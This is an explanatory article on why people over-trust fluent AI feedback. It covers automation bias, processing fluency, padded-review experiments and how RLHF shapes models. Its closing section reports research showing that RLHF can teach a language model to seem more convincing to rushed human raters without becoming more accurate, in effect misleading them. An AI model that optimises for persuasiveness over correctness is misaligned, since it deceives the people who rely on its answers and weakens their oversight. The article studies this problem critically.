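# False confidence from AI-generated feedback: when fluent critique hides weak substance

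## What false confidence in AI feedback means and how it can be measured

AI feedback means the comments, criticism or advice that a language model (an AI system trained to produce text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) writes about a piece of work. Researchers now receive it on manuscripts, programmers on code, students on essays and professionals on their decisions. It is usually fluent, orderly and long. False confidence means trusting such feedback, or work it approved, more than its content supports. Psychologists studied a similar problem in people using cockpit aids long before language models could write reviews. Much of the evidence on AI reviewers dates from 2026.

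A blog post by the programmer Jesse Squires, *AI Code review is always wrong* (March 2025), describes a small example. An AI tool commented on a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. The code was in Swift, where programmers mark a value as "optional" if it may be missing, and a program crashes if it forces access to a missing value. The tool recommended a safer way of reading one value on the grounds that this "prevents potential crashes if the value is nil", nil being Swift's word for missing. But that value was not optional, so it could never be missing and the crash could not happen. The code contained two properties with similar names, one optional and one not, and Squires had already handled the optional one correctly.

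A reader could spot the mistake only by checking the code, because the comment named a real danger in Swift and proposed a standard remedy. Squires granted that the advice would have been good for code that force-unwrapped an optional value, which this code did not. Squires checked the code, but suspected that a student or an intern might have believed the tool.

That is one annoyed expert's guess about other people, and AI code review has improved since. *The Sashiko patch-review system*, a notice on the news site LWN.net, gives a developer's own measurement of a later tool that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. The tool found 53% of 1,000 bugs. The sample contained only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the human score was bound to be zero. Anyone who took Squires's title literally would now reject much sound criticism.

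### Surface quality and substance

Surface quality covers fluency, structure, length, tone and apparent thoroughness, all of which a reader can judge without opening the work under review. Substance covers whether the criticisms are correct, important and supported, and whether the reviewer found the serious problems. Judging substance requires examining the work, which takes time and often specialist knowledge. This is roughly the effort the reader hoped to save by asking for feedback. Researchers are also tempted to measure what is easier to judge. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI reviewers often measure fluency, overlap with human reviews or general helpfulness, but not whether the system identified the most scientifically important problems.

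False confidence depends on the reader as much as on the feedback. Even a strong review can mislead a reader who assumes it is complete, while a weak one creates no false confidence in a reader who knows it is weak. Some confidence in AI reviews is deserved. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat, on every measure they could construct, reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. A reader who fully accepts that result can still be overconfident, because a review can beat human reviewers without finding most of the errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts a trial in which 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, so a review could do much better than they did and still miss half.

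False confidence is more likely when a reviewer detects some types of error better than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists "false confidence from uneven per-error-type detection" among the risks of using AI reviewers at scale. In the study's astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence prompt, found 80% of the planted numerical errors and 22% of the planted citation errors. An author who sees such a reviewer catch several arithmetic errors may well assume that it checked the references just as carefully.

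### Whom it misleads

Much of the research concerns peer review, in which journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a manuscript before deciding whether to accept it. At a journal, an editor reads the reviews and decides, while at a large computer-science conference, a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs each paper's reviews and recommends a decision. AI feedback can enter this process at several points, and the people involved differ in how well they can check it.

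Authors know their own work best and can often recognise a wrong criticism, as Squires did. They are less able to notice that a criticism is missing, because they would have fixed the flaw if they had seen it. A polished report with only minor criticisms can lead them to stop looking for flaws.

A reviewer who relies on AI could check every comment against the manuscript, but may be using AI to avoid reading it. Any comments the reviewer doesn't check are still submitted under the reviewer's name. In programming, human reviewers often write only a minority of the comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests in popular repositories.

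The decision-maker (an editor, an area chair, a manager) reads the review but has often only skimmed the work. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) raises this problem with a study in which King and Worthington asked former editors which reviews they preferred. Li argues that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers cannot truly evaluate the scientific depth of a review. The objection applies equally to editors' everyday work.

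Decision-makers also tend to treat agreement between reviewers as a sign that the reviewers are right, and a shared AI critique can easily produce agreement. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the same AI-generated critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to establish an effect, but an area chair who saw the first set could not tell that they were all based on the same critique.

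Researchers often supplement human readers with an AI judge, a language model that rates the quality of a text, including another model's feedback. An AI judge is much cheaper than an expert, but it too can reward surface quality. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares human and machine drafts of literature reviews, experts ranked the human drafts first. The AI judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's drafts, at 310 points against 2,490 on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. A study that relies on such a judge to compare human and AI feedback may therefore reproduce the error it was designed to measure.

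### Errors of commission and errors of omission

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads to two kinds of error, which Linda Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An error of commission is following automated advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Squires would have committed an error of commission by rewriting the code to prevent the impossible crash, and an error of omission by approving the code because the tool had not flagged a real bug elsewhere in the pull request.

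In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events (89 correct responses against 84), so a tool can improve the average result and make its own failures more dangerous.

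Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pattern in a task closer to professional feedback. They gave 120 medical students nine simulated patients, each with one mistake in the list of drugs to prescribe. Students missed the mistake in 49% of cases without software alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the software overlooked the mistake and wrongly flagged a safe drug, students missed the mistake in 78% of cases and left out the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. Neither aid was a language model and neither wrote more than a short message, so these results show that people rely on automated advice, but not how much polished writing adds to that reliance.

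Errors of omission are much harder to notice than wrong comments, because an author can check a comment against the work but has nothing to check when a comment is missing. An author who checks every comment from an AI reviewer and finds them all correct learns how often its comments are right, but not what share of the work's flaws they cover. Everyday experience with a careful but shallow reviewer therefore tends to raise trust in it.

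Finding what a review left out requires information from outside the review. One method is to plant errors in the work being reviewed. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and so knew what each AI system should have found. All seven errors that every system missed were passages Litvak had deleted, such as a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, so the systems too had trouble noticing omissions. Another method is to search the work independently for important concerns that the review left out. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) does this after each AI system has committed to a final review. Both methods take far more work than reading the review, and ordinary users do not use either.

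### Putting a number on it

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reviewer separates flawed work from sound work. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds. Specificity is the share of sound work that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because it can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everything or perfect specificity by flagging nothing.

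The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 30% of manuscripts have a serious flaw, one each, and that an AI reviewer finds 40% of these flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound papers. Its sensitivity is then 40% and its specificity 80%. Out of 1,000 manuscripts:

| | AI reports a serious flaw | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed manuscripts | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Sound manuscripts | 140 | 560 | 700 |
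| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 manuscripts with a clean report, 180 (about 24%) have a serious flaw, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 24%. A reader who believes that the AI finds 90% of flaws expects only 30 flawed manuscripts to get a clean report, alongside the 560 sound ones, and concludes that the chance of a flaw is 30 in 590, or about 5%. The reader's false confidence is the difference between 24% and 5%, which is 19 percentage points.

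In general, if p is the share of flawed work, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c). False confidence is the difference between this chance calculated with the true values and with the values the reader assumes. It depends on how common flaws are as well as on the reviewer. With the same AI and the same mistaken reader, the gap is 6 percentage points if 10% of manuscripts have a flaw and 32 points if half of them do. A reader who knew that the AI finds only 40% of flaws would have no false confidence, though the 24% risk would remain.

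"Clean" here means that the report raises no serious flaw. A clean report may still contain three pages of sensible remarks on notation and missing references, which might lead a reader to put the sensitivity at 90%. Overestimating the sensitivity also makes the reader too confident in reports that do raise a flaw. In the table, 120 of 260 such reports (46%) are right, but this reader would expect 66%.

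Published figures can rarely be used directly in this calculation. Litvak measured sensitivity but not false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did measure false alarms, but their false-positive rate is the share of an AI reviewer's flags on unaltered papers that turn out to be clearly false, not the share of sound papers that it flags. The unit of counting also matters. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute among Linux developers in which one side said the tool had a hit rate of about 60%, and the other replied that this counted whole reviews, not comments. If each review had five comments and one correct comment made it a hit, a 60% hit rate could mean that as few as 12% of comments were correct. Many studies therefore count review items, each of which is one criticism of one aspect of the work.

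What the reader believes is no easier to measure, because stated trust can differ from actual reliance. On a questionnaire, Skitka's students put their aid's reliability in announcing events at 81%, when it was actually 94%, yet they relied on it too much during the task. A study of stated trust therefore can't replace a study of reliance, or vice versa.

### The kinds of evidence

Studies of AI feedback differ in which part of the gap they can reach.

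- Experiments on wording and length hold the content of a text steady and change its form. They can show whether form alone moves a reader's judgement.
- Tests with a known right answer use planted flaws or settled judgements. They measure how much an AI reviewer finds and, in the better designs, how often it raises a false alarm.
- Expert audits go through a review one item at a time, as 45 scientists did for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Are the individual criticisms correct, important and supported?
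- Blind comparisons, King and Worthington's among them, ask which of two reviews a reader rates higher without knowing who or what wrote it.
- Experiments in which people work from AI advice, built like the prescribing study, show whether people follow bad advice and overlook what the advice leaves out.
- Evidence from live use shows what happens when real decisions are at stake. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, and *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) traces how programmers responded to 54,713 AI review comments.
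- Studies of learners set students' opinions of AI feedback beside what they go on to learn from it, and so test whether satisfaction is any guide to benefit.
- Trials of remedies change the feedback, the instructions or the order of work. Does the reader's trust then move closer to what the feedback deserves, or does it merely fall?

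## Theory: why polished feedback is taken for good feedback

Several mechanisms could lead a reader to trust polished feedback too much. Some are errors of judgment, such as mistaking ease of reading for truth. Others are rational. For example, a busy reader may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Most of the evidence comes from studies using trivia questions, admission essays, lectures and flight simulators, so it can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strongly it affects someone reading an AI review.

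### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. True statements are often easy to process because they are familiar or fit what the reader already knows, so ease is a reasonable clue to truth. But readers notice the ease without noticing its source, so they may also be more likely to believe a false statement when clear type or smooth prose makes it easy to read. If so, we would expect readers to judge a well-written criticism more likely to be correct than a clumsy version of the same criticism.

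In the classic experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only the colour of the text (*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 1999). The 229 students judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", and more often called a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be real. Aktepe and Heck ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer (*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, 2025).

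Repetition also makes statements easier to process, and its effect on belief is much better established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Ease may not be the only cause, since repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory. Either way, a review that raises the same concern in its summary, list of weaknesses and conclusion could make that concern more believable without adding any evidence.

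Feedback is prose, and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested how word choice in prose affects readers' judgments. In one experiment, 71 students read excerpts from graduate school applications. For some students, Oppenheimer had replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest thesaurus synonyms. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the altered ones −2.1. Clumsy substitutions might have caused the drop, so Oppenheimer later simplified a sociology abstract by a similar mechanical rule. Students rated the author of the simpler version more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 against 4.26.

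These results are weaker than the article suggests. The test statistic for the admissions experiment corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although Oppenheimer reports it as below 0.05. An older experiment also found the opposite effect. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, asked 32 management professors to rate the competence of the research in four journal passages, and they gave lower ratings to simplified versions. Armstrong concluded that obscure writing impresses academics, but the professors also gave slightly lower ratings to versions of two passages that were made harder to read (3.6 against 3.9 for the original, and 4.1 against 4.3). They may have preferred the style they were used to. If so, an AI review might impress readers more by sounding like a normal referee's report than by being simple.

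Ease also depends on the reader. Schwarz (2023) lists applicable knowledge, ability and motivation among the things that affect it, so a review that is easy for a specialist to read may be hard for a student. Readers can also correct for irrelevant influences. When Oppenheimer's readers could see an obvious, irrelevant reason why a text was hard to read, they overcorrected. People who know that AI prose is always smooth might likewise overcorrect and mark down a sound AI review.

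If ease makes readers less careful, difficulty might make them more careful. An experiment with 40 people seemed to confirm this, because they solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled it with 16 replication attempts, involving over 7,000 people in all. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with easy fonts and 1.42 with hard ones. A replication entry in a public database, FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, gives a similar result for logic problems, with a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original study. Collins, in *The study that just won’t die*, found people still recommending the idea as a way to make users check AI output.

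### The illusion of understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write out how each one worked, and then rated their understanding lower. They had mistaken familiarity with the device for knowledge of its mechanism.

Something similar could happen with feedback. A reader might see a comment that a study suffers from selection bias, meaning that the people in the study differ from the people it is supposed to describe. The reader knows the term, feels that the criticism makes sense and moves on. If they tried to explain how selection bias would have changed this result, they might find that the comment gave no reason to think it had. Asking readers to explain a criticism in their own words should therefore lower their trust in vague comments.

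It might lower their trust in good comments too. Meyers (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion for unrelated ones, so the exercise may make people less confident in general. These experiments concern people's confidence in their own knowledge, not their trust in someone else's critique. In laboratory studies, learners tend to think they know material better when it seems easy to process, even when that ease does not predict their test results. Serra, in *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, questions whether these findings matter in real classrooms.

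### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that style can win over an audience dates from 1973. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in the education of physicians and introduced him as "Dr. Fox", with an impressive but fictitious biography. The lecture consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. He gave the hour-long talk three times, each followed by half an hour of discussion, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They rated it favourably on a questionnaire, and Armstrong writes that none of them realised it was nonsense.

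The study had no control group, and its yes-or-no questions may have favoured agreement. The researchers concluded that the audience had an illusion of having learned, but they never asked whether people had learned anything. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to university students and asked them that question. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that the students still rated the lecture favourably, even after a warning about the tendency to agree with questionnaires, but almost all said they had learned nothing. People can enjoy a performance without believing its content, so a study that asks only whether readers liked an AI review may overstate how far the review fooled them.

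Weak feedback is more likely to make some good points and miss others than to be pure nonsense. Ware and Williams (1974) tested a situation closer to this in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, one for each combination of 26, 14 or 4 teaching points and a lively or flat delivery. Ware and Williams replaced the missing teaching points with unrelated examples, descriptions of experiments without results, and talk about what the lecture was going to cover. Each of 207 students saw one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

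| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively delivery: average rating | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Lively delivery: average test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat delivery: average rating | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Flat delivery: average test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the 14-point one. When it was lively, their ratings did not differ significantly by content, although their test scores fell as the content shrank. With only about 35 students per lecture, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. Still, it suggests that an attractive style makes missing content harder to notice, which is the main worry about a polished but incomplete review.

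Students did, however, score higher after the lively lectures, and the lively lecture that covered 4 points produced the same average score as the flat one that covered 26. Four points can hardly have taught that much, so the livelier lecture may have made students try harder on the test, a possibility that Ware and Williams raise. Authors may likewise put more effort into using feedback that is pleasant to read.

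### Lost signals

Before language models, a long review with page references and suggested fixes took hours to write. Few people would spend those hours without reading the manuscript, so an editor could reasonably treat length and detail as signs of care. A model can write such a review in minutes, whether or not its analysis is sound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may add to the problem. It trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, which can reward polish along with substance.

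The argument assumes that surface features used to carry information. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues offer some support for this in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*. They examined 299 preregistered replications, repeat studies whose methods researchers fixed in advance, and found that a paper's wording helped predict whether its result would replicate, even after they accounted for the study's design, results and authors. Papers with replicable results tended to use detailed, complex and confident language. But the study looked at papers, not reviews, and readers may not use the patterns that a statistical analysis finds.

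Some made-up numbers show how much an editor could lose. Suppose half of all reviews are careful, and that 80% of careful reviews and 20% of careless ones are long and specific. A long, specific review then has an 80% chance of being careful. Now suppose that with the help of models, 95% of careful reviews and 90% of careless ones are long and specific. The chance falls to 51%, and an editor who still believes 80% is overconfident by 29 percentage points. In general, the odds that a review is careful, once the editor has seen the feature, are

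prior odds × (share of careful reviews with the feature ÷ share of careless reviews with it).

As the two shares approach each other, the feature stops telling the editor anything.

Reviews can still be good when their length and detail no longer help an editor identify the careful ones. If models also raised the share of careful reviews from 50% to 90%, a long, specific review would have about a 90% chance of being careful, and the editor's 80% estimate would be too low. If the theory is right, readers with a lot of experience of AI text should learn to give length and detail less weight.

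### The cost of checking

A comment usually points to a specific part of the work, so checking it may take only a few minutes. Finding a flaw that the AI missed means reviewing the work again. Readers are therefore likely to check the comments without looking for missed flaws, even if the polish of the feedback doesn't influence them.

This can be a sensible choice for a reader who knows the risk. Suppose a clean AI report leaves a chance r of a serious flaw, a second review would find a share s of such flaws, and a missed flaw adds L hours of later work. The second review is worth doing when r × s × L exceeds the hours it takes. In the earlier illustration, the true risk after a clean report was 24%, but an overconfident reader put it at 5%. If a second review takes six hours and finds half of the flaws, and each missed flaw adds 60 hours of later work, the review saves 0.24 × 0.5 × 60 =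 7.2 hours on average, slightly more than it takes. The overconfident reader expects it to save only 1.5 hours, so they skip it and lose the best chance of discovering that their 5% estimate was wrong.

On this account, readers should find more of the flaws that feedback missed when the stakes are higher or when checking takes less effort, as it does for specialists. There is little direct evidence on this. Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the students in Skitka's flight simulation could check their instruments at a glance and still overlooked events that the automated aid had not flagged.

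### Where automation bias comes from

Pilots show the same tendency. In simulator research by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so. When interviewed, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert, only reduce its power to idle.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and gave three main reasons for automation bias. People prefer to make decisions in the way that takes the least mental effort. They credit automated aids with better analytical ability than their own. They also put in less effort when they share a task with a person or a machine, because they are no longer solely responsible for the result.

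Attention connects these causes. People tend to monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks to do, and they direct their attention to wherever it seems most needed. An aid that has worked well for a long time seems to need little attention, so people check it less, a habit researchers call learned carelessness. An author with a deadline may develop the same habit. After several useful AI reviews, the author may stop rereading the manuscript for errors, work through the comments instead, and eventually treat finding errors as the tool's job. Any flaw the tool misses then goes unnoticed because nobody is looking for it.

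People monitor an automated aid much better when its reliability varies over time, so a reviewer whose comments are consistently good may encourage the least checking. Experience does not prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Adding people may not help either, since crews noticed no more of an aid's failures than individuals did. In one study, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Training has had conflicting results. In one study it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while in another it reduced errors of omission among student pilots.

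The evidence for automation bias is strongest for simple alerts and recommendations. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI in medicine comes from single studies or studies with design limitations. Written feedback, unlike an alarm, also gives reasons, and some research suggests that people adjust their reliance on an aid when they know how it reaches its conclusions. But reasons help only readers who examine them. The comment Squires received, for example, gave a clear but false reason for its advice.

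### Algorithm aversion

People also sometimes show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, even when the algorithm performs better. Other experiments have found the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation, so neither tendency describes people in general.

People become more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, because they forgive its errors less readily than a person's, even when it makes fewer. They are also more averse when the decision involves moral or emotional judgment, the stakes are high, a human expert is available, or the alternative is their own opinion. They accept algorithms more readily for routine, technical tasks and when they keep the final decision themselves. People are more prone to automation bias when their workload is heavy, when the aid has usually been right, or when they have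 little confidence in their own ability.

AI feedback can meet both sets of conditions. An experienced programmer who catches a tool reporting a nonexistent crash may dismiss its next ten comments, while a student who is unsure of the subject may accept them all. The type of error also matters, since a false criticism can reduce readers' trust but an omission they don't notice will not. Readers may therefore come to distrust a reviewer that raises many problems, including some false ones, and trust one that raises only a few safe points, even if the first finds more of the serious flaws.

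### Predictions that experiments can test

Most of these mechanisms would lead readers to overrate polished feedback. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one feature of the review or the task at a time.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add length but no new criticism | Ratings rise if readers take length as a sign of effort. Fluency gives no reason for a rise, since extra text is not easier to read. |
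| Put the same criticisms in simpler words | Ratings rise if fluency matters most. They fall if readers expect a review to sound technical. |
| Remove the most serious criticism and keep the style | Ratings barely change if readers check only what is present. They fall more among readers who have already reviewed the work themselves. |
| Vary style and content together | Ratings follow content closely when the style is plain and loosely when it is attractive, as with the flat and lively lectures. |
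| Reward readers for finding flaws that the AI missed | Readers find many more if cost was the obstacle. They improve less if other tasks still compete for their attention. |
| Tell readers that a model wrote the review | Ratings fall if algorithm aversion dominates. Readers who have adjusted to the lost signals give less weight to length and polish in particular. |

The test of added length separates two of the explanations most cleanly, and researchers have already run it on conference reviews.

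## Experiments on how wording and length change judgment

These experiments change a text's form while keeping its content as constant as possible, so that any difference in readers' judgments must come from the form. They can't show how good real AI feedback is, because length or style could improve readers' opinion of an excellent review as much as their opinion of an empty one.

### Padded reviews

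Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested the effect of added length at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They chose ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a "uselessly elongated" version by hand. Their filler came from four places:

- They repeated the heading of each box on the review form as an opening sentence.
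- They repeated the reviewer's summary of the paper under strengths and weaknesses.
- They wrote out the multiple-choice answers, such as the ratings for soundness and presentation, in words.
- They copied in the paper's own abstract.

The average review grew from 268 words to 755 without gaining a single criticism.

The evaluators were 334 reviewers and 124 area chairs from the conference. Each received one paper and, at random, either the original or the padded version of its review. None had handled that paper before, so they could not recognise the padding. On a 7-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29, a difference of 0.56. If we pick one evaluator of each version at random, the padded review has the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding raised scores less among area chairs than among ordinary reviewers (0.39 against 0.58), but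 there were too few area chairs to be sure of the difference.

Evaluators also rated four specific qualities on 5-point scales. Padding raised their ratings by 0.83 points for whether the review "covers all the required aspects", 0.37 for being constructive, 0.31 for supporting its claims and 0.25 for showing an understanding of the paper. The increase for coverage matters most for false confidence, because people who overrate a review's coverage can miss what it left out. Part of that increase may be justified, since the padded reviews discussed soundness and presentation in words where the originals had only a ticked box. The increase for supporting claims is harder to justify, because the padded reviews contained no new evidence for their claims.

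Readers may have taken length as a sign of effort, which would explain this result. Repetition could also have contributed, because it makes statements seem truer. But the padding mostly repeated summaries of the paper, which should have helped the rating for understanding most, and the padding helped that rating least.

The trial used only ten reviews. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study but didn't know it was about length, and their ratings had no consequences. Goldberg and colleagues ran the trial before AI-written reviews became common, so evaluators may be less impressed by length now.

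The result helps interpret studies that compare ratings of human and AI reviews. If the AI reviews are about three times as long, length alone could explain a lead of half a point on a 7-point scale, but not a lead of two points.

### When length is a real clue

Longer reviews often get better ratings in non-experimental data. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of reviews with people's judgments of how well the reviews were supported by evidence. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.77 in a set of 50 reviews and 0.33 in a larger set of 509. We can't tell from these correlations whether the longer reviews were better or the raters were biased toward length.

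*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how easily such a correlation can mislead. Six AI judges marked short exam-style answers against a rubric, a list of the points a good answer should include. Within each question, longer answers scored higher, with typical correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But two groups of answer sheets scored almost the same (0.875 and 0.868), even though answers averaged about 230 characters in the first group and about 520 in the second. Longer answers to a given question tended to include more of the required points, which the judges rewarded. The comparison does not fully rule out a bonus for length, which could have offset slightly worse answers from the wordier writers.

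Mori and colleagues also looked for a measure of quality that padding would not affect. They took 1,000 reviews from ICLR 2019, had a language model label half of them sufficient and half deficient, and lengthened each review by appending a summary of it. Before padding, the sufficient reviews were a little longer (367 words against 308), so length was somewhat related to quality, at least by the model's standard. Padding barely changed the share of claims that came with evidence, which went from 0.45 to 0.47.

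They had also trained a model to predict people's ratings of reviews. On the larger set, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those ratings, higher than any other measure they tried. Yet it scored the deficient ICLR reviews slightly higher than the sufficient ones. A measure can therefore agree fairly well with human ratings and still fail to identify the better reviews.

### What authors reward

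Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 ordinary evaluations of NeurIPS reviews, including many by authors rating reviews of their own papers. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance. To check whether those reviews were better, the researchers matched 418 pairs in which the same author had rated one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews had similar lengths, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. Authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher, about two and a half times the effect of padding.

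Unlike authors, area chairs, fellow reviewers and outside experts showed no strong preference for favourable reviews. This suggests that disappointment explains much of the authors' preference, although some authors may have spotted real mistakes in the unfavourable reviews that other evaluators missed, since they know their papers best. When a study asks authors to rate AI feedback, a lenient AI reviewer may therefore get higher ratings than a strict human one without being more useful. Comparing reviews that reach the same verdict would help to remove this advantage.

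Ratings of reviews are noisy even without these biases. When two evaluators ranked the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings.

### Longer explanations from AI

The padding trial used human reviews, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested length with text from language models. Participants saw questions from a multiple-choice exam set and a trivia collection, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

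The main experiment on wording had 179 participants and tested nine styles of explanation, which combined three levels of expressed confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths (long, short or no explanation). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The answer to each question stayed the same in every style, so the style could not affect whether the answer was right.

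People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

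Unlike the NeurIPS padding, the longer explanations contained extra reasoning. A specialist might have used it to spot errors, but most participants lacked the knowledge to check it. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, their own answers were right 33% of the time, and the model's answers were right 39% of the time. Their position is closest to that of a student or manager who receives AI feedback on work outside their expertise.

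Participants sensibly trusted answers much less when the wording expressed doubt. The models' internal probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better than people did after reading the default explanations, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers therefore kept only the responses whose stated confidence matched the internal probability. With these responses, people's confidence tracked accuracy more closely, but they did not answer more questions correctly. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

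Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, gave people a choice between two AI responses to the same query, one of which was objectively better. Many participants trusted the worse response more when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. People ask for these qualities in feedback, and language models produce them easily.

### How RLHF works

Readers' preferences can also shape the models themselves through RLHF, which has three steps:

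1. A language model writes several responses to a request, and people say which they prefer or rate each one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a request and a response and returns a score.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

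In the second step, developers often assume that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If people chose longer responses because they were more thorough, the reward model may learn to score thoroughness, length or both, because the two occur together in the data.

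*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set and found that when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Neither preference is necessarily a mistake, because a list may be the best format for many questions, but a model that optimises for these features will also use them where they don't help.

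Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct answer; the judgment of a person with limited time, who can miss subtle errors; and the reward model's score, which approximates that judgment. Training raises the reward model's score and may also make the model more convincing to people without making it more accurate, even though nobody intended this.

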